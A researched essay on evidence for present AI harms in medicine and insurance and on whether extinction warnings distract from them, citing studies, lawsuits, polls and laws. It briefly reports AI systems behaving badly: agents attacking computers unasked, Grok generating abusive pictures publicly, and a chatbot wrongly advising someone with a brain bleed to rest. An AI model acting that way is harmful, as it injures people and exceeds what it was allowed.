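A company can reduce harm from its own design by changing weights or removing features, as the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to do. Misuse is usually harder to stop, because the person responsible can move to another tool. The Grok episode involved both design and misuse. Users chose the victims, but the chatbot produced the pictures publicly and at enormous scale until X changed the rules, which it could have done before any pictures appeared.

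## What is known about harm from AI in medicine

Medicine is the critics' other main example, and Jecker and colleagues took some of their cases from it. Hospitals keep detailed records, so researchers can often compare a program's predictions with what happened to the patient. But most studies count misleading scores, false alarms or missed growths without counting the patients who became sicker as a result.

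### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, and some use an algorithm to choose who gets it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used one. It was meant to find the patients who would need the most care, but it predicted each patient's future costs instead, because need is hard to measure and every payment leaves a record.

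Sicker people generally cost more, but spending also depends on whether a patient can get to a doctor. For example, two people might have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will give priority to the first person, who already has good care.

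In the United States, Black patients tend to have lower medical costs because they have had less access to care. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that a better measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This problem is usually called label bias, which *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* defines as training a model to predict a biased substitute for the thing its users care about. The checklist describes a related mistake in a stroke risk model that treated colon cancer screening and sinusitis as predictors. Neither is relevant to strokes, but people with either on record see doctors more often.

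The mechanism is clear and the fix was fairly simple. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm. They also warned that they had studied only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The checklist nonetheless says that cost-based algorithms create disparities for tens of millions of patients. Many of those patients would not have qualified for extra help under any formula, and nobody has counted how many of the people passed over became sicker.

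### False alarms about sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a program that repeatedly scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

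Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the program in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The program raised alerts in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the program flagged only 843 of those, missing two-thirds. About 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

The program's use of antibiotic orders as a clue was probably one weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order may add nothing. Results also varied greatly between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the program scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests of how often it rates a patient with sepsis above one without, where random guessing would score 0.5.

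Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. They set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Out of every 100 patients flagged by the new version, between 13 and 26 had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7 to 14 for the old version.

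Most alarms are still false because sepsis is uncommon. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed it. The rates Wong and colleagues report for the new version work out roughly as follows.

| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| All | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

The program wrongly flags only 17% of patients without sepsis, but there are so many of these patients that 163 of the 188 people flagged don't have it.

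A false alarm takes up a nurse's time but seldom hurts the patient. The greater danger is that staff who see mostly false alarms will start to ignore the alarms, or will feel reassured when none sounds. These studies did not measure how often either happened. When the new version was right, its warning typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered the first relevant test or antibiotic. These early warnings might save lives despite the false alarms, but Wong and colleagues tested only the predictions, not whether more patients survived.

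In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients. Critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from ordinary problems like this, but there is no evidence that concern about superintelligence led any hospital to keep the old version.

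### Insurers' prediction tools

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the American government's health insurance for older people. In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans sued the company over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at the age of 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the program, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted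 length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

Posts on social media often claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which says that about 90% of appeals succeeded but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, if the company cut off 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal, 18 would win, and the other 9,980 cases would remain unexamined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high for the whole group. But 18 in 10,000 is too low, because some frail and elderly patients surely gave up on claims they would have won.

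Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market are less extreme. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, for a total of roughly 300,000 reversals. These figures include refusals in which software played no part.

The court has not yet ruled on whether the nH Predict software decided anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth calls the claim that it did a "faulty premise". The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so using software in their place could be a breach of contract.

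In March, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict program works, how much money it was expected to save, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, but not its source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the subsidiary naviHealth in 2019. Because the company began using both at the same time, this finding does not establish how much of the increase was due to the program.

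A verdict is at least a year away. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, and the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other members (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a defence against claims that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

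Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar class action. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that members accuse the company of not telling them it used AI software to make coverage decisions.

Plaintiffs suing Cigna alleged that software called PxDx rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires. The case ended without a trial on 13 August 2026, when the court dismissed it a day after a joint filing by the parties, according to Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v Cigna Corporation et al*. In an earlier ruling, the judge accepted that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis",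 and a program that checks whether a treatment matches a diagnosis may not use machine learning, so the case may have been about automated refusals more than AI.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Patients also use AI that no hospital or insurer chose for them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. They ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults to test whether this helps.

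Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

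When given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as people using the models, but was clearly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high.

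Users and models both left out relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the user's opening message left out important details in 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all the conversations. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and users were poor at telling which to believe.

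Small differences in wording could lead to very different advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The usual safety tests would have missed these failures. A model could score above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about a topic where fewer than 20% of its human users succeeded. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

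The experiment ran in the autumn of 2024, and today's models are much stronger. A newer chatbot might close some of the gap by asking better questions, but only another test with real users could show that. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, tested five public chatbots in April 2026 and found that some gave safe answers significantly more often than others. But they sent each chatbot 53 prepared questions, one message at a time, so their results are weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to a worried patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

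The study by Bean and colleagues gives good reason not to rely on a chatbot as a first point of contact with the health service. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots made people's decisions more dangerous, since the control group sought the wrong level of care just as often. A chatbot poses a further risk to someone in a mental health crisis, because it may influence that person as well as misinform them.

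### Whether doctors lose skill

AI that works well might still do harm if doctors become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial that turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

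In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of more than 27 years in practice.

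A comparison of two periods cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or a tighter schedule could explain the result. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

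The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, found per colonoscopy hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063. The lower detection rate may therefore not have put many patients in danger.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the AI,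 and did not fall below their original rate after they stopped.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, the Polish one. That is too little evidence for a general claim that AI is making doctors less skilled.

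If the Polish result is correct, it also weakens some of the evidence in favour of AI. After doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in more colonoscopies with it (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), but both rates were below the 28.4% they had achieved before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the advantage of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

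### A large trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that AI can improve care comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists used AI to read the mammograms of half the women, and two radiologists read each of the others without AI.

The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs working without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

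Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause illness. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings is a better sign of benefit, since these include fast-growing tumours that the screening missed. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that AI can do some of the radiologists' work without making screening less accurate, though it does not yet show that fewer women will die.

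The trial also gives a baseline for judging errors made with AI, since screening by two radiologists without AI missed about a quarter of cancers. A count of an AI system's mistakes means little without a count of the mistakes people make doing the same job.

### Why nobody knows the total

Researchers have measured how often these systems get things wrong, but they have mostly had to infer how many people were hurt. To calculate deaths from a false alarm rate, they would need to know how often nurses ignored a correct alert and whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Even the error rate of the insurers' tools is unknown outside the companies.

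Some harm goes uncounted. If a patient dies of sepsis after a program failed to raise an alert, the death certificate will list sepsis. If a program gives a patient a low score for extra help, the patient will probably never learn that the score exists. Humana's members say the company did not tell them about its software, and people cannot appeal against a program they have never heard of. The hospital or insurer that would be liable for an error is often best placed to find it.

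Other claims overstate the harm. The 90% figure for nH Predict comes from a tiny group of appeals but is used as if it represented every patient. Results from 2024 models may not apply to the chatbots people use now, and an algorithm tested at one medical centre may perform differently at another. Some critics also count any automated decision as a harm from AI, even when a simple rule made it.

Better records would answer many of these questions. Hospitals could note when software contributed to a decision and compare patients' outcomes before and after installing it, as the Polish clinics did. Insurers could have doctors review a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. At UnitedHealth, anywhere from 18 to 9,000 of every 10,000 refusals may be wrongful, and such a review would provide an estimate.

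## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

An experiment should be able to detect whether reading about extinction makes people care less about harms such as sexual deepfakes or wrongly refused insurance claims. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments between February and June 2024. Opinion polls, search data and foundation grants offer weaker evidence about what happened outside the experiments.

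### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

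Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The questionnaires covered three things:

- capability, or whether AI would cause a given harm or be able to;
- likelihood, or how probable the harm was within ten years;
- impact, or how significant the harm would be if it happened.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

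The study had 69 preregistered hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the paper also includes p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The table gives the effects of reading the extinction headlines.

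| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
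| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In Study 1, contrary to the distraction argument, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm. This effect was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant.

The result closest to showing distraction comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction gave ratings 0.42 points lower for how much immediate harms would matter if they happened. Jecker and colleagues' contrast effect would lead us to expect this, but the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold for significance.

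Study 3 did not replicate the fall. It was the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so an effect could also exist only in Britain.

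In Study 3, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd, because the question asked how significant each outcome would be if it occurred, and human extinction should rate higher than biased hiring. Some participants may have rated extinction as less bad because they doubted it would happen. If so, the impact scale is a poor measure of the contrast effect.

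The article's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms, but the text reports only that there is no consistent evidence that they do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes also makes a weaker claim than the title, that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

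### What one reading cannot show

Participants saw five headlines once. Someone who follows the news may see hundreds over several months, and the effect could build up or wear off. Both groups had also lived through the open letters and resignations of 2023. If those events had already reduced concern about present harms, they would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

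A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, but the argument that attention is finite is about what people do when they have to choose, as an editor does with one front page. Rankings force a choice, and Hoes and Gilardi collected them in their first two studies, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but do not settle how the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

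### Which warnings move people to act

In October 2025, a group of campaigners tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. This forced respondents to place some messages below others, even if they found all 18 alarming.

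Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Three messages per theme are a small sample of what could be said. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, and a better-written extinction warning might also have been better received. Participants were also reporting what would move them, which is easier than signing anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw losing one to AI as a reason for political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

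If people find extinction the least compelling message about AI, hearing it seems unlikely to reduce their concern about jobs and children. But critics could reply that this makes the warnings more wasteful, because every interview about extinction takes time that could have gone to a subject voters would act on. That would be a loss for people harmed by AI even if nobody became less concerned about them.

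Extinction warnings work so badly that their supporters have to explain why they should continue with them. Trippenbach and colleagues take the danger of extinction seriously but propose campaigning on present harms instead. They hope that anger over AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help to contain more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots.

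Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data are volatile, but reports of a present harm seem to have raised more interest in regulation than any extinction warning did.

### Polls before and after September 2026

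Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, before the resignations and essays of September 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two priorities. About 2% thought it likely and did put AI in their top two. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who prioritized AI did not expect it to cause extinction, and presumably had some other reason. At that point, voters were paying very little attention to either extinction or AI's present harms.

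The September warnings then received enormous coverage. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fear didn't necessarily nearly triple over the summer, because people can be somewhat concerned that something could happen without thinking it likely.

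The same poll has a better test of distraction, because it repeated a question from March. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from six months earlier. That figure should have fallen if the warnings had reduced everyday worries, but it might have risen without them. Semafor reported in the summer that nearly four in ten Americans believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before, in polling by Bentley University and Gallup. Two polls therefore cannot rule out that the warnings prevented a rise.

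Americans also seem to distinguish between kinds of danger. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The poll followed weeks of news about agents that had attacked computers without being asked.

A week later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

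Worry about jobs was already growing before September. According to Gallup (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%.

Surveys over a longer period also don't show one fear replacing another. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between December 2022 and August 2023, extinction warnings first reached a wide public, but ChatGPT also spread, so we can't tell from the poll which of them worried people. Still, general concern about AI in daily life rose while extinction was in the news.

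YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms, the effect should be easiest to see among liberals, so it would be useful to know whether they became less worried about bias or privacy over the same period.

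Large majorities of Britons worry about both AI's future threat to humanity and its present harms. A YouGov survey found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. When Britain's official statistics office asked adults about AI's negative effects in June 2026, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news or information is fake, and 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent (ONS, 2026).

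### Searches and followers in 2023

Interest in present harms does not seem to have fallen when extinction first became big news, in the spring of 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher afterwards than before. Prominent critics of extinction warnings also gained Twitter followers faster during those months, and Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each gained a large number at about the time the warnings peaked. This may be partly because journalists who cover a warning look for someone who disagrees with it.

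Interest in AI in general was growing then, so a rise in searches for bias proves little. An online analysis from late 2023 tried to correct for this growth with a simple causal model, in which general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and present harms, and interest in existential risk may also directly affect interest in present harms. It estimates how many standard deviations searches for a subject change when searches for existential risk rise by one standard deviation.

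| Search subject | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |

These effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a subject from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile. For most of the other people and organisations, the estimate was too close to zero to show whether interest rose or fell. The fall for copyright is the clearest sign of displacement, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The smaller fall for "AI ethics" is more relevant, though searches for that phrase still rose overall.

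The model's estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drives both kinds of search, which is surely false. A new chatbot could prompt searches about extinction and copyright in the same week. The model also estimated that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, which suggests that effects of 0.1 may be noise. The analyst, who works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, considered the analysis weak evidence and thought the argument over distraction less important than the argument over how large the risks are.

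### Grants, newsrooms and researchers

Buolamwini's complaint was about money as well as attention. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from biased AI, and Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Both organizations depend on large foundations, as does a smaller group, AI for the People. Dividing each grant by the number of years it covers allows a rough comparison of their grant funding in 2021 and 2023.

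| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but did not say over how many years.

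These grants make a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics very unlikely, but they do not rule out a slower loss. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may date from before the warnings, and MacArthur may have made its 2023 grants before the spring. The figures also include no renewal of the $1 million that MacArthur gave DAIR over two years in 2021. If extinction warnings drew money away, a little-known group studying benefit fraud algorithms would probably lose funding before Buolamwini or Gebru did, because donors would abandon famous organisations last.

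Extinction warnings could also displace news coverage of present harms without the effect showing up in a poll. Hoes and Gilardi, citing research on British headlines, write that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes. That makes the critics' complaint about prominence plausible, but a newspaper can add stories about extinction without dropping any about bias. To test for displacement, researchers would have to count both kinds of story in the same newspapers before and after a wave of warnings, such as the one in September 2026, and allow for the overall growth in AI coverage.

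No single danger dominates experts' concerns about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and asked each to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, each area would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the area closest to the extinction warnings, was chosen by 21.6%.

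A five-year horizon probably favours nearer dangers, and experts may worry about different dangers from those they are paid to study. Counts of papers and grants in AI ethics and AI safety would be more informative, provided they covered several years.

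## Whether extinction warnings shape law and shield companies

Extinction warnings could lead legislators to neglect present harms even if the public stays just as concerned about them. Many critics suspect that AI companies give the warnings partly to encourage that neglect.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rewrote the critics' case as a list of premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and looked for evidence for each one. Most of the seven researchers are philosophers. One, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter asking for a pause. If an executive's employer is a reason to discount his opinion of AI, Uuk's employer is a similar reason to discount this paper, although the paper relies on public evidence that readers can check.

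### The argument as a list of premises

In this reconstruction, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write bills about possible future AI.

A linking premise adds that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI causes today.

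This version is harder to defend than it needs to be because it requires all four effects, when a critic could make the case with one. It also leaves out research grants and the contrast effect that Jecker and colleagues described, so someone could reject all four effects and still think the warnings distract people.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that extinction warnings caused the growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the alarm. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on present harms.

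That explains 2023 well, but the years before it less well. Seymour points out in Jacobin that fear of dangerous AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety. Worry about extinction therefore helped create two of the companies that investors have since funded, whatever its effect on total investment.

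The reply to the argument about executives is that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that technology executives are prominent because they are already rich and powerful.

Signatures are a poor measure of influence, since a professor's counts the same as that of an executive who meets ministers. Hearings are closer to lawmaking, and Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. However, one hearing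 was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. If industry witnesses were as common at those two as at the others, extinction warnings do not explain why they were invited.

The reply about framing is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence that companies steer debate toward the future. Their main example is one episode from February 2024, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. An apology after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of what a company prefers to discuss when it has a choice.

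Their other example is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. This doesn't rule out the critics' claim either, because a company could silence its staff about present problems while its executives give interviews about the distant future.

News coverage is better evidence. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed a sample of it and found that journalists wrote most about risks to society, such as economic and political ones, and next about legal rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. If companies were trying to fill the news with warnings of extinction, they had had little success when the sample was collected. That was before September 2026, when the balance may well have changed.

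Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk.

They dispute the linking premise, arguing that attention to one danger can increase attention to another, and cite Erich Grunewald's 2023 data on searches and grants. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while some accounts of existential risk imply that cleaning it would achieve nothing. They also defend the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's 2023 summit, arguing that international meetings deal with global problems and that climate summits put global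 warming ahead of habitat loss. Here they assume that extinction is the global problem and present harms are local. Critics would point out that companies hire poorly paid data workers in one country to build products for another.

### Laws on severe risks

The extinction warnings reached lawmakers. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions this as one example of the statement's influence.

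California's legislature passed the first major American bill on the subject, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made it easier for the state to sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it might burden the state's AI companies and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, which is far short of extinction. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators dropped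 safety and liability provisions from the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

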